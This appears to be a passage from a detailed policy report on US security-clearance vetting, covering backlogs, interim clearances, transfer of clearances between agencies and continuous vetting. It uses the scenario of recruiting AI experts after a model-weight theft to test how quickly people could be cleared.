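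According to Czyz, the department spent $2.4 billion between fiscal years 2017 and 2024, about $1.1 billion to develop NBIS and $1.3 billion to keep the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. GAO considers that cost estimate reliable but not the program's schedule. The program has not identified its critical path, the sequence of tasks that determines the earliest possible finish, or analyzed which risks could delay it. Its managers replied that a critical path would misrepresent how they develop software, in short cycles with frequent changes.

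The evidence supports GAO's position. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the council postponed at least 46 percent of the milestones that depend on NBIS. Overbaugh told the committee in February that earlier assurances from DCSA's leaders had been "too rosy".

The NBIS delay has postponed automated decisions on low-risk cases, which would leave adjudicators more time for difficult ones. It has also postponed a single store of vetting records, so agencies still ask people for forms and fingerprints the government already has. In a GAO survey, a third of agencies said the delays had disrupted their adoption of continuous vetting. But DCSA cut its inventory by about two-thirds in 2025 without the finished system, so NBIS can't be the main limit on how quickly it investigates.

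### Priority for 500 reservists

A planner might move a small group to the front of the queue to spare them the wait. Five hundred AI reservists would be about 0.3 percent of an inventory of 152,000. DCSA finishes roughly 390 Top Secret investigations a day, so putting the reservists first would delay other Top Secret applicants by about a day.

Priority would therefore remove most of the wait for a free investigator while barely delaying anyone else. It would not speed up replies from former employers or records searches at foreign universities. Some steps would still have to happen in order, including the decision after the investigation and the SCI approval after that.

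The council's quarterly figures do not separate expedited cases, so the remaining time is uncertain. Its targets for a reformed system are 45 days for a high-risk investigation and 15 for adjudication. Those are averages for ordinary applicants, and a case that never waits for staff should take less time. A month is a plausible guess for an applicant with a simple history, but the researcher's case could easily take longer because of a brother and former colleagues abroad.

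Some evidence from the White House suggests that priority can't reduce the process to days. In January 2025, President Trump authorized incoming White House staff to hold interim Top Secret and SCI access for up to six months, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Few applicants could have a stronger claim to priority, yet the administration let them start work before their investigations were finished. It may also have had political reasons, and the example does not show how quickly DCSA could have finished the investigations.

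Priority would also have to apply at every stage of vetting. DCSA can move a case to the front of its own queue, but other agencies may control the polygraph examiners and the decision on SCI. The reservists might be concentrated in a few places. Five hundred applicants are a tiny share of the national workload, but if 300 of them live around San Francisco, they could overwhelm the investigators there. Video interviews would let DCSA spread that work across the country.

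### If every agency hires at once

The 0.3 percent figure is based on everyone else's hiring continuing as usual. A severe AI crisis could also lead the military, the intelligence agencies, the cybersecurity agency and their contractors to recruit in the same weeks. If requests rose by a quarter for six months while DCSA's capacity stayed the same, about 125,000 extra cases would accumulate, and the inventory would grow from 152,000 to about 277,000, close to its level in September 2024. At 2,740 cases a day, staff taking cases in order would need about 100 days to reach a new one.

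The queue would also outlast the crisis. If requests then returned to normal and DCSA could finish 10 percent more cases than arrived, it would need about 15 months to work through the extra cases. Experience after 2001 suggests that even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats all cases alike and a security emergency is likely to increase the share that need Top Secret investigations. Training more investigators also takes time, and the bureau's hiring in 2017 did not stop its inventory from growing.

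A reservist at the front of the line would still avoid most of this wait if few others were there. The wait for a priority case depends on how many cases have the same or higher priority, not on the whole inventory. If agencies marked 30,000 Top Secret cases as urgent, DCSA would need about 77 days to finish them at its current rate. Agencies have an incentive to mark cases urgent, and the council already cites requests for mission-critical functions as one reason for the growth in 2026. For priority to work in a general emergency, someone with authority over all the agencies would have to decide whose cases go first, preferably beforehand.

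An emergency could also reduce vetting capacity. If attackers got into the vetting systems again, as they did in 2015, officials might have to shut down some systems just as requests were increasing. In a December 2025 report, GAO called on the Defense Department to address the cybersecurity of its background investigation systems.

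## Interim clearances and starting work before vetting ends

Even at the front of the queue, the researcher would probably wait weeks for a final decision, but she might not need one to begin work. The 1995 executive order on access to classified information lets an agency grant temporary eligibility before the investigation ends. Officials usually call this an interim clearance. People often confuse it with an agency's decision to let a new employee start work, or with an emergency disclosure of classified information to someone who has no clearance.

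### Temporary eligibility under the 1995 order

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, allows temporary eligibility only in "exceptional circumstances", when official work must begin before the investigation and adjudication are complete. The investigation must already be under way, and the government must then expedite it. The researcher therefore has to submit her questionnaire before she can read the reports.

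Only security staff whom the agency's head has authorized to decide eligibility may grant an interim clearance. The official who telephoned her can ask for one but can't approve it, however senior he is. The security staff must justify the interim clearance and warn her in writing that her access depends on a favorable result. If the final decision goes against her, the agency must immediately end her access and any assignment that requires it.

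An interim clearance also covers less than a final one, giving access only to "particular, identified categories" of information that the work requires. Her sponsor would therefore have to name the subject, such as intelligence on the stolen weights. She would still have to sign the nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

A separate provision covers people who already hold a clearance. For example, an engineer at a federally funded research center who has a Secret clearance may receive temporary access to Top Secret information for up to 180 days. The need must come from an operational or contractual emergency that officials do not expect to recur, and a written record must list the specific information. If another agency owns that information, it must agree to the access. This route is probably safer than an interim clearance for a newcomer, because the engineer has already gone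 through one investigation.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the detailed policy for both routes. ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020) also covers one-time access to classified information and temporary permission to hold a sensitive position, meaning a job in which someone could damage national security. The policy applies across the executive branch and replaced investigative standards from 1997.

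### The checks that come first

The 1997 standards were undemanding at the Secret level. An applicant had to complete Standard Form 86, an adjudicating official had to review it favorably, and the agency had to request an expedited check of records but did not have to wait for the results.

Interim access at the Top Secret, SCI and Energy Department Q levels required more checks. For people the government had never investigated, officials also had to review relevant FBI criminal and investigative records and search two indexes of earlier government investigations, according to the text on CustomsMobile, which reproduces federal regulations. The agency had to request a full background investigation immediately, but access could begin before anyone interviewed neighbors or contacted former employers.

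Interim checks work best for people with simple histories. An investigator might eventually establish that a researcher's foreign ties are harmless, but the official deciding on her interim clearance would have little information beyond the form she filled out. Any doubt counts against her, so she could be denied an interim clearance and still receive a final one months later. Interim clearances may therefore be least useful for hiring some of the people a government most wants.

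The checks are also weak against deliberate deception. Fingerprints and police files can reveal a conviction that an applicant left off the form, but they are unlikely to reveal a secret relationship with a foreign intelligence service. Interviews have at least some chance of uncovering one.

### What an interim clearance does not open

Under the rules for contractors, an interim Secret clearance does not give access to SCI, Restricted Data about nuclear weapons, NATO information or communications security material (the codes and equipment that protect government messages). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an interim Top Secret clearance is enough for communications security material at the Secret and Confidential levels, but Top Secret material of this kind requires a final clearance.

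Access to SCI requires separate approval even after an interim Top Secret clearance, so the researcher could pass the early checks and still be unable to read the reports about who is downloading the file.

Temporary eligibility can also cause difficulty when several agencies are involved. If someone's eligibility is temporary, the 1995 order requires that any other agency considering giving them access be told so. An AI crisis could involve Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies at once, and each could be more cautious about its own files than the sponsoring agency was.

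Under the 1997 standards, interim clearances lasted until the investigation and adjudication ended, although the agency could withdraw one at any time if unfavorable information appeared. Jones's *Interim Security Clearance* says that for contractors, the federal rule now caps an interim clearance at one year unless the responsible authority approves an extension.

### Starting a job before the final decision

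A new employee may be able to start work before vetting is complete, without any access to secrets. To allow this, agencies make what the Performance Accountability Council calls a preliminary determination, a decision to accept a manageable risk. They base it on partial evidence, such as a clean form, fingerprints and the record checks most likely to reveal a problem, while the full investigation continues.

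The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers undergoing vetting can start work before a final decision. This figure covers all kinds of federal work, including jobs that never involve classified information, so it is not the share of clearance applicants who receive interim clearances.

The estimate is also rough. No central database holds the figures, so the council asks each agency for them and has limited ability to audit the answers. About half of agencies responded in the previous quarter. Thirty now say they can report decision times, up from two in fiscal year 2024, but they do not all measure them the same way. Agencies that keep good records may also decide faster, in which case the true share would be below 80 percent.

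The mix of jobs also affects the overall share. The number of preliminary determinations jumped in April to June 2026, largely because the Agriculture Department tripled its low-risk cases and Homeland Security doubled its cases in the highest tier. More seasonal workers could raise the share without making it easier for a Top Secret applicant to start early.

By the end of fiscal year 2028, agencies are supposed to be making these preliminary decisions within 45 days for most high-risk cases and 25 days for moderate-risk ones. The researcher would gain more than three months over the latest 148-day average for a final decision, but a two-week crisis would end before either deadline. An emergency team would need a much faster procedure than the one the council is building for ordinary hiring.

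Once the researcher had permission to start, she could do a good deal without a clearance, such as testing a public model for similar abilities or, if the company agreed, examining its logs.

### Emergency disclosure without a clearance

The government can sometimes share classified information with people it has not vetted at all. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency authority* (2010) lets an agency head, or an official the head designates, disclose it to people who are not routinely eligible for access, but only when there is an imminent threat to life or the disclosure is in defense of the homeland.

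The rule's conditions include sharing the absolute minimum needed, limiting the number of recipients and using approved government channels where possible (FindLaw). Under another regulation (FindLaw, 2025), Homeland Security has already delegated this authority to certain employees, so its staff don't have to reach the department's head in an emergency.

This is the only one of the three permissions that could plausibly work within hours for someone with no vetting. If intelligence suggested that a group was using the stolen model to make a pathogen, an official could show the researcher one report and ask whether the group's method was feasible. Disclosure would be harder to justify if the thieves had copied the weights but nobody knew their intentions, because the threat might not be imminent. The rule also suits a single urgent question better than two months of work with an intelligence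 team.

Ordinary one-time access can be much slower, even for people the government knows well. The Department of the Air Force (2026) requires that requests for retired generals and certain former senior officials be submitted at least 21 business days before the access date. Each request must include a commander's memorandum explaining the compelling need, and the person receiving access must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

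| Permission | Required first | Who decides | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim clearance | Completed form, favorable early checks, investigation under way | Authorized security staff | Access to named categories of classified information |
| Preliminary determination | Clean form, fingerprints and selected record checks | The employing agency | Starting work, but not access to secrets by itself |
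| Emergency disclosure | Imminent threat to life, or defense of the homeland | Agency head or designated official | The minimum information needed for the emergency |

### How much risk an interim clearance adds

The most useful figures would be the numbers of interim clearances that agencies grant, refuse and later withdraw. The council's supplement counts preliminary determinations but gives none of these numbers. It also does not compare the conduct of people on interim clearances with that of people whose investigations are complete.

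The 98 percent approval rate gives a rough idea of the risk. If a government gave interim clearances to 100 outside experts and the early checks caught nobody, about two people would get temporary access and later be rejected. The early checks should catch some of them, but the failure rate among new applicants may be higher than 2 percent.

Those two people would not necessarily be spies, since an adjudicator might reject someone for unpaid debts or for lying about drug use. Someone like that might work for a month without leaking anything. The calculation also doesn't estimate how much damage one determined spy could do. An agency can limit that damage by showing a newcomer a few reports in a supervised room instead of giving them access to a whole database.

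A completed investigation does not remove the risk either. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, passed British vetting before joining the American atomic bomb project, and he gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Oppenheimer and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a government putting outside scientists to work before it had decided whether to trust them. Many had been researching the bomb at universities before the Army took control in 1942, so security officers had to vet people who already knew much of the secret.

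J. Robert Oppenheimer became director of the Los Alamos laboratory before he had a final clearance. His brother, his wife and several friends had been Communists, and Army counterintelligence officers objected to him. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, ordered them to clear Oppenheimer without delay, regardless of the information they had about him. Groves called him "absolutely essential to the project".

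Oppenheimer led the laboratory until the bomb was built, and there is no reliable evidence that he gave secrets to the Soviet Union. But his case does not show that provisional clearance is safe, because Groves made an exception for one man whom the Army had already investigated and continued to watch closely. Los Alamos was also a guarded, isolated site where censors read the mail. A modern agency would not have that physical control over researchers scattered among universities and companies.

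Officials returned to their old suspicions of Oppenheimer after the emergency. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance after a hearing that reexamined his prewar associations. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. An expert who enters government work under an exception today might reasonably worry that officials will judge the same facts differently once they no longer need the expert's help.

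### The January 2025 memorandum

In January 2025, President Trump ordered immediate interim Top Secret and SCI clearances, lasting up to six months, for everyone on a list from the White House Counsel, the president's official lawyer. In the order, he blamed a backlog for keeping new staff out of the White House. Authorized security staff would ordinarily have decided each case.

The six-month limit was about 25 days shorter than the 206-day average for new Top Secret cases at the time. White House cases may well have moved faster, but a staff member whose case took the average time would have lost access before a final decision, even if he had submitted every form on the first day.

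Homeland Security Newswire cites an MS Now report that Natalie Harp, one of the president's closest aides, worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal vetting process. According to that report, she declined several times to begin the process, submitted the forms only after colleagues raised concerns and the president intervened, and has since received a clearance.

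The article says only that Harp may have had interim access under the memorandum. If she did, her case departed from the 1995 order's usual terms, because an initial investigation can't begin until the applicant submits the form. The president has authority to make exceptions for his own staff. One case isn't enough to tell how many others on the list also delayed their paperwork.

### When access outlasts the investigation

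The argument for using interim clearances more widely in a crisis is strong. Nearly all applicants eventually pass, the final decision takes months, and a mistake about a dangerous AI system might do more harm in a week than a temporary responder would be likely to do. The full investigation may also offer little protection during a short assignment, since a researcher could be back at her university before it finished. Safety would then depend on the early checks and on how much the agency let her see.

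The objection to interim clearances concerns people who stay. In the article, the former CIA official warns of the danger when access and the investigation "cease to move together". Once an expert is at work, the agency has less reason to chase a missing form, and she has less reason to send it. She also becomes harder to remove once a team depends on her. Granting thousands of interim clearances at once would make this worse, because all the investigations would be urgent and few could be given priority.

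There is some evidence that agencies can leave security questions unresolved for a long time. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an inspector general's findings about staff at Homeland Security. The department disputes any suggestion that they held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting. These employees were not emergency recruits, so the case gives little indication of how often interim clearances run on too long.

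An agency could reduce this danger without giving up early access. It could activate the researcher's account only after investigators had accepted her form, and set the account to close on a fixed date. An official outside her team could then decide whether to extend it, after checking that the investigation was still moving. The automatic closing date would also end access in cases where no decision ever comes.

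## Moving a clearance from one agency to another

An agency can avoid much of the risk of an interim clearance by calling on someone the government has already investigated. Suppose, instead of the university researcher, it calls a machine-learning specialist at a National Laboratory with an Energy Department Q clearance. He should be able to start within days, because federal agencies generally have to accept each other's vetting decisions. Officials call this reciprocity or, more recently, transfer of trust.

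### The rule and its exceptions

In the 2004 intelligence reform act, Congress required all agencies to accept investigations and clearance decisions that another authorized agency has completed. An agency may not investigate someone who already has a current investigation or clearance at the same level. It also needs approval from the official who oversees clearances, now the Director of National Intelligence, to add any requirement of its own other than a polygraph. The director can block the transfer of a particular person's clearance on national security grounds.

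The law binds only federal agencies, and AI companies have no comparable duty to accept each other's vetting.

Agencies appear to have been slow to comply with the 2004 provision, judging by the instructions that followed. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the director's office, lists a memorandum and a policy on the subject from October 2008. In 2013 Congress told the president to draw up a strategy and schedule for carrying out that provision, according to a note in the U.S. Code. When the director issued a new directive in November 2018, the Federation of American Scientists called agencies' reluctance to recognize each other's clearances one of the "most vexatious aspects" of the system.

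That directive, the Security Executive Agent's *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), takes its name from the title the director holds when setting clearance policy. In an ordinary transfer, the receiving agency may not ask for a new Standard Form 86, judge the old investigation afresh or start new checks. It may ask what has changed since the person last filled out the form and look into those changes. The duty to accept has several exceptions:

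| Situation | What the receiving agency may do |
|---|---|
| New information suggests the person may no longer qualify | Look into it before deciding |
| The last investigation is more than seven years old | Refuse, or accept it and start a reinvestigation immediately |
| The earlier agency recorded an exception, such as a waiver, when it approved the person | Decide on its own assessment of the risk |
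| The person has only interim, limited or one-time eligibility | Refuse |
| Another agency has denied, revoked or suspended the person's eligibility | Refuse, normally for at least a year after a denial or revocation |
| The person needs SCI, Restricted Data or a special access program, and a law called the Bond Amendment disqualifies them | Refuse |
| The director has approved extra requirements for the agency | Apply those requirements |

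Special access programs are classified projects with tighter limits on who may take part. As continuous vetting replaces reinvestigation, fewer people will have a recent investigation on file, so the seven-year limit could affect more people. The director can waive the limit.

A missing polygraph is not an exception to the transfer rules. The new agency must make a preliminary decision on the transfer, then test the person and base its final decision partly on the result. It must accept another agency's test if that test is suitable and recent enough. Someone who has never taken one has to wait for an examiner, so the effect is much the same as an exception.

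Agencies don't always describe acceptance as a duty. The Department of Commerce's *Investigative Reciprocity* guidance says that a new employer "may accept" an earlier decision. This could be loose wording, but a security officer who relied on it might think acceptance was optional.

### The steps in a transfer

The receiving agency's security staff first look up the person's clearance. In 2004 Congress ordered the government to set up a single clearance database within a year, but GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) described three. Most civilian agencies use the Central Verification System, the Defense Department has its own, and the intelligence agencies use Scattered Castles. Staff can open Scattered Castles only from a secure room approved for SCI, which some agencies don't have.

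If the record shows active eligibility at the right level and no exception applies, the new agency has five business days from receiving the case to accept the eligibility. If the record is unclear or the old investigation falls short of the required standard, the new agency's staff may need the full file. The agency holding the file has 10 business days to respond to a request for it. If that agency did not conduct the investigation, it refers the request to the one that did, which then has 10 business days to respond.

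Under the directive, the five-day limit excludes the time an agency spends waiting for the file, making additional checks or arranging a polygraph. An agency could therefore take two months over a transfer and still report that it had met the deadline.

The clock also doesn't cover the separate suitability check. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has its own rules for accepting another agency's suitability decision, and its *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026), in effect since September 2, explains how agencies should apply them. Even after a clearance transfers, the person may therefore still have to wait for the personnel office.

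Much of the repeated work comes from a defect in the records system. GAO found that the Central Verification System could not hold a clearance decision and a suitability decision for the same person at the same time. Staff usually recorded the clearance, which they thought was more important. The next agency then found no suitability decision and had to ask the previous agency for its records.

Even a complete record might not show whether a clearance could move, because OPM requires the main duties of the old and new jobs to match. An old conviction might not matter in a research post but could rule someone out of law enforcement. The databases did not list duties, so staff often had to go back to the investigation.

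According to the Performance Accountability Council, OPM began letting agencies work around the missing entry in September 2025 by basing the suitability decision on a favorable clearance decision already in the database. This should spare many people a second wait, although agencies still have to weigh the risk in each case.

### GAO's study of how transfers work

GAO surveyed 31 of 83 agencies for the 2024 report. It chose all 15 cabinet departments, ten of the largest independent agencies in their size categories and the six intelligence agencies that employ 80 percent of the intelligence workforce. All 31 replied. The sample was not random, so the percentages don't represent the whole government, but it included most of the departments that would probably need cleared AI experts.

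Seventeen agencies said that distrust of other agencies' clearance processes affected their transfer decisions at least occasionally. One objected that other agencies gave people SCI access without requiring a polygraph result of "no significant response". Another thought that agencies applied the guidelines inconsistently, and perhaps subjectively. Some responded by ordering another polygraph, updating an interview or investigating further. Officials in the intelligence director's office told GAO that some agencies may reinvestigate people or decide their cases again before accepting their clearances, contrary to the directive.

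This finding is easy to exaggerate. According to The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem*, Representative Kweisi Mfume told a 2024 hearing that more than half of the surveyed agencies distrusted others' vetting and felt they had to duplicate it. But of the 17 agencies that reported distrust, 12 said it "rarely" affected their decisions, four said "sometimes" and one said "often". GAO did not count how many repeated the work. Distrust could also be greater than the survey suggests, because admitting to it came close to admitting to breaking the rules.

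Bad records were a more common problem. Twenty-eight agencies said the databases at least occasionally lacked information they needed for a transfer, and 22 called incomplete or inaccurate records their most significant difficulty. Eleven mentioned missing details such as the final decision or a break in federal service. Six said intelligence agencies did not enter polygraph information in Scattered Castles, so a receiving agency might not know that someone had already taken the test.

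Staff at 23 of the 30 agencies that answered the question had at least occasionally waited too long for a reply when they contacted the previous agency to fill these gaps. There was also confusion about whether they should be asking. Thirty of the 31 agencies said they contacted the previous agency, but in July 2023 a senior official in the director's office told GAO that doing so was not part of the process.

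Despite these problems, 66 of the 109 contractors who told GAO they had recent experience of clearance transfers were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the system. GAO had contacted 600 contractors and heard from 293. Their main complaint was poor communication. Of the 48 who answered a question about delayed cases, 40 said agencies rarely or never told them what was happening.

*Security Clearance Reciprocity Obstacles and Opportunities*, a 2019 paper by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an industry group, said that some intelligence agencies refused transfers while a reinvestigation was open, even if it had turned up nothing harmful. It also said that some judged the same investigation twice against the same standard, first for Top Secret and then for SCI. INSA's members have a commercial interest in faster transfers, and the paper predates some of the current reforms.

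### The missing data

GAO could not establish how often agencies refuse transfers or how long transfers take. It examined the figures the director's office collected for fiscal years 2019 through 2021 and looked closely at five agencies' reporting. Two of the five, DCSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, had not reported refusals or the reasons for them. DCSA said its computer system could not record them, and it began recording them by hand in 2023.

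The director's office did not know how many agencies should have been reporting. It had planned to collect data from more than 115 agencies but received some from only about 90, and its officials could not explain the difference. For fiscal year 2019, it first gave GAO transfer data from 16 agencies, then found more and supplied data from 43. If an agency left the transfer section blank, officials assumed it had handled no transfers. Because of these gaps, nobody can say with much confidence whether agencies outside the Defense Department normally accept clearances from other agencies.

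GAO made eight recommendations, and none had been fully implemented by mid-2026. Six were for the director's office, including a plan to address distrust between agencies and clear guidance on contacting a previous agency. Officials there told GAO in December 2025 that they were working on all six but had not finished any. OPM had partly carried out the other two, on accurate records and information sharing, as of the last updates in February and May 2026.

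GAO's July letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), singled out the need for better databases for clearance transfers. It also noted that the director's office had implemented 48 percent of GAO's recommendations from five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government.

### From 65 days to two

The Defense Department's figures show a large improvement. David Cattler, then DCSA's director, told the 2024 hearing that clearance transfers into the department took one to three days, down from 65 in 2020, according to The Cipher Brief. For April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council reported an average of up to two days. These are the government's own figures, but a change in counting alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

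The two-day figure applies to decisions DCSA makes within one department, where the same agency handles the cases and keeps the records. It does not show how long the CIA or the Energy Department would take to accept someone. The council plans to extend the measure to the rest of the government when NBIS, the delayed vetting computer system, can supply reliable data. Even then, the measure may not cover the intelligence agencies, because officials in the director's office told GAO that those agencies did not plan to use NBIS.

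Transfers can be slow even inside a single department. *Reports on reciprocity for security clearances inside of departments and agencies*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires every department to report each year how many people waited more than two weeks to have their clearances recognized after moving between its offices.

### A week at an intelligence agency

Suppose an intelligence agency wants the laboratory specialist for five working days, to advise on what thieves could do with the stolen model. His background investigation should be good enough, because Q, Top Secret and SCI access all require the same level of investigation. The Department of Energy updated its rules in January 2018 to apply the current national standards for eligibility.

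Whether the agency treats his week as a visit could matter more than anything in his file. If he comes as a visitor while the Energy Department remains his sponsor, the directive's rule on interagency visits and information exchange requires the agency to accept his active eligibility and bars it from asking for updated security information. The agency can't object that his investigation is eight years old or that his approval included a waiver. His laboratory's security office could confirm his clearance on Monday, and he might be in a meeting the next day.

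If the agency instead puts him on a task force, the visit rule does not apply. The agency's security staff have five business days to decide on the transfer, which is as long as the job itself lasts. They could also refuse him because his investigation is eight years old. If the agency hired him directly, it would probably have to consider his suitability as well.

The visit rule does not give him SCI approval he has never had. If the Energy Department has already arranged that approval, the agency can brief him on the particular material and show him the reports he needs to know about. If not, he could start with Top Secret material outside SCI while the agency considers his nomination, but a polygraph requirement could easily take the rest of the week. His clearance also has to be current. If he had left the laboratory the year before, it would have lapsed and different rules would apply.

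The agency should therefore invite him as a visitor and check before he travels whether he has SCI approval and a recent polygraph. Emergencies often last longer than planned, so it should also start the formal transfer on his first day. If his week on the team becomes two months, he will probably no longer count as a visitor.

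## Continuous vetting after a clearance is granted

An agency that borrows the laboratory specialist may be relying on an eight-year-old investigation, but the government has probably been checking records about him ever since, which reduces the risk. Under continuous vetting, computers keep searching for new information about clearance holders, and security staff follow up on anything worrying. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Energy Department has nearly 121,000 cleared employees under such checks.

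### The end of reinvestigation

Until recently, investigators reinvestigated cleared people on a fixed schedule. In 2017 the interval was ten years for a Secret clearance and six for Top Secret, according to Jones in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*. Officials had lengthened both intervals because of the backlog. Someone arrested a month after an investigation could keep a Secret clearance for almost a decade before investigators looked at them again, unless they or a colleague reported the arrest.

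The 1995 executive order still requires periodic reinvestigation, and a 2017 amendment added a requirement for continuous evaluation. In February 2020, the intelligence director's office and OPM decided that an agency satisfies the reinvestigation rule by enrolling its staff in a continuous vetting program that meets minimum standards, according to a fact sheet that Jones cites. Officials could therefore end routine reinvestigation through guidance, without a new law or executive order.

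DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Agencies had requested only 73 in the previous three months, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The exceptions are mostly for resolving serious problems that continuous vetting has found, and they will last until new types of investigation are available.

DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractor employees would no longer need reinvestigation. Jones explains that they must instead update their questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. They must also report events such as foreign contacts as they happen. The questionnaire and reports can reveal information that no database holds, but only if the person answers honestly.

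### From a record to a decision

Agencies enroll their staff in one of two services, DCSA's Mirador or the Continuous Evaluation System run by the intelligence director's office. GAO describes the checks as covering public records, government data and information from the person's own agency. Criminal and financial records are the main sources, but Jones declined to print an exact list because published versions contradict each other. The council also planned to begin enrolling contractors' employees in March 2026 in Rap Back, an FBI service that notifies an agency when an enrolled person's fingerprints turn up in a new arrest.

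If police arrest the laboratory specialist for drunk driving, the arrest record triggers an alert once it reaches the system. A reviewer then has to confirm that the record concerns him and not someone with the same name, find out whether he has already reported the arrest, and judge whether it matters. Jones stresses that an alert is only information to review and does not suspend anyone's clearance.

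A reviewer can close many alerts from the record alone or after a call to the person. If questions remain, DCSA can open an investigation limited to that issue. An adjudicator then decides whether the person should remain eligible.

The specialist would normally keep his access in the meantime. If the concern were serious and he worked for a contractor, DCSA could suspend his eligibility while it investigated. Taking it away permanently requires a formal process that begins with a written Statement of Reasons, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on the recruitment site that Jones edits.

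### The rollout to 2028

The Performance Accountability Council is introducing continuous vetting in three stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. It says the second stage checks more data sources than the first. The third depends on new functions in the NBIS computer system, which is delayed, so for now the checks run on older systems. Overbaugh told Congress that NBIS would make real-time continuous vetting possible, which suggests that some of today's checks run with a lag.

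The council's reports for April to June 2026 give the following position:

| Group | Stage reached | Share enrolled | Next planned step |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security positions, including all clearance holders | 1.5 | Treated as complete | Stage 2.0 in fiscal year 2028 |
| Public trust positions with no national security role | Mostly 1.5, some 1.25 | 54% | Whole group at 1.5 or 2.0 by the end of 2027 |
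| Low-risk positions | Not started | None | Enrollment from July to September 2027 |
| Everyone the government vets | Mixed | 78% | Full enrollment by September 2028 |

The second group was supposed to be fully enrolled by September 2025. The share enrolled rose from 35 to 54 percent in one quarter, and the Department of Homeland Security has agreed to enroll people faster. The Performance Accountability Council has asked agencies for new headcounts after the recent cuts to the federal workforce and expects the total to fall, so part of any further rise in the percentage may come from a smaller headcount. The council rates its progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

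These delays matter little for AI experts who already hold clearances, because the government enrolled clearance holders in continuous vetting first. They could affect experts who advise an agency in a public trust position without access to classified information.

### How many alerts there are

The number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in April to June 2025, according to Czyz. The council publishes later figures only as a bar chart without numbers. Jones measured the bars and estimated that alerts containing new information peaked at about 125,000 in July to September 2025, then fell to about 50,000 in the next quarter and 53,000 in the one after. The council has not explained the fall.

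Its chart separates new alerts from those that the person or someone else had already reported, but it prints no values, so the share of new alerts can't be stated precisely. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report FY2025 Quarter 4/FY2026 Quarter 1* gives a more useful figure of about 1.13 new alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. That is about 4.5 a year for every 100 people. Some people presumably set off more than one, so well over 95 percent of those enrolled should have no new alert in a year.

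Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, several times as many as the council's chart shows for DCSA's service in any quarter. The department probably counts every match, however trivial. It rated 92 percent of the alerts low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, or about 10,000 high-risk alerts. Reviews took an average of 13 days.

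Investigations that follow from alerts have grown much faster than alerts. The Performance Accountability Council's count of open cases tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in April to June 2026. Overbaugh's total for investigations of specific issues was 7,600 for all of fiscal year 2025. If the two figures cover the same kind of case, DCSA would need more than three years to finish the open cases at the fiscal 2025 pace.

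A surge in new alerts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jones estimates that alerts had already fallen by more than half since the previous summer. Staff may have been processing alerts from that summer's peak several months late. DCSA may also be using narrow investigations for problems that it would once have handled with a full reinvestigation.

### What contractors complain about

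Contractors complain mainly that they can't tell what is happening to an alert or how long it will take to resolve. LaToya Coleman, who runs security at the contractor ManTech, told the industry advisory committee on September 2, 2026, that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' security officers in resolving alerts.

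Her first complaint matters more for emergency staffing. Because new information can hold up a transfer, the laboratory specialist could keep working in his own job with an open alert, but the same alert could block his move to a crisis team.

Tom Giancoli, a DCSA official, told the meeting that the agency was collecting more information about how it manages and resolves alerts. Jamison also reports that DCSA has had trouble reaching some of the people the alerts concern, so some of the delay arises outside the agency. A security officer who sees the employee every day could probably reach them quickly, which supports Coleman's second request.

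Giancoli said about 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. Even a small proportion of slow cases could affect thousands of these workers, but nobody has published the proportion. In September, ClearanceJobs was still asking how many alerts the system generates and how quickly staff resolve them. Better statistics may not settle the matter soon, because the data GAO found unreliable in its 2025 audit included figures on continuous vetting.

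### What record checks find and what they miss

Record checks work well for events that institutions write down, such as arrests, convictions, bankruptcies and unpaid debts. A computer can find these records without anyone's cooperation. The checks also give people a reason to report problems themselves, since the agency is likely to find out anyway.

Foreign intelligence services try to leave no record that continuous vetting could find. Ana Montes, a senior analyst of Cuban affairs at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years before her arrest in 2001. She acted out of conviction and accepted almost no money, so there were no debts or unexplained deposits to find. Changes of allegiance are just as hard to detect, because a person can come to sympathize with another government without doing anything that appears in a database.

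Reinvestigation did not reliably catch spies either, and Montes passed a polygraph while working for Cuba. But reinvestigations for Top Secret clearances included interviews, whereas investigators now interview acquaintances mainly when they already have another reason for concern.

Colleagues' reports therefore matter more under the new system. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. His supervisors had caught him taking notes from intelligence reports he had no reason to read, but he kept his access until shortly before his arrest. Continuous vetting picks up such warnings only if someone in the workplace reports them, because they don't appear in court or credit files.

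### Whether it finds problems sooner

The best available evidence is DCSA's own estimate, which appears in the Performance Accountability Council's report for late 2025. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problematic behavior an average of three years earlier than before in high-risk positions and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The council does not explain how DCSA calculated these figures.

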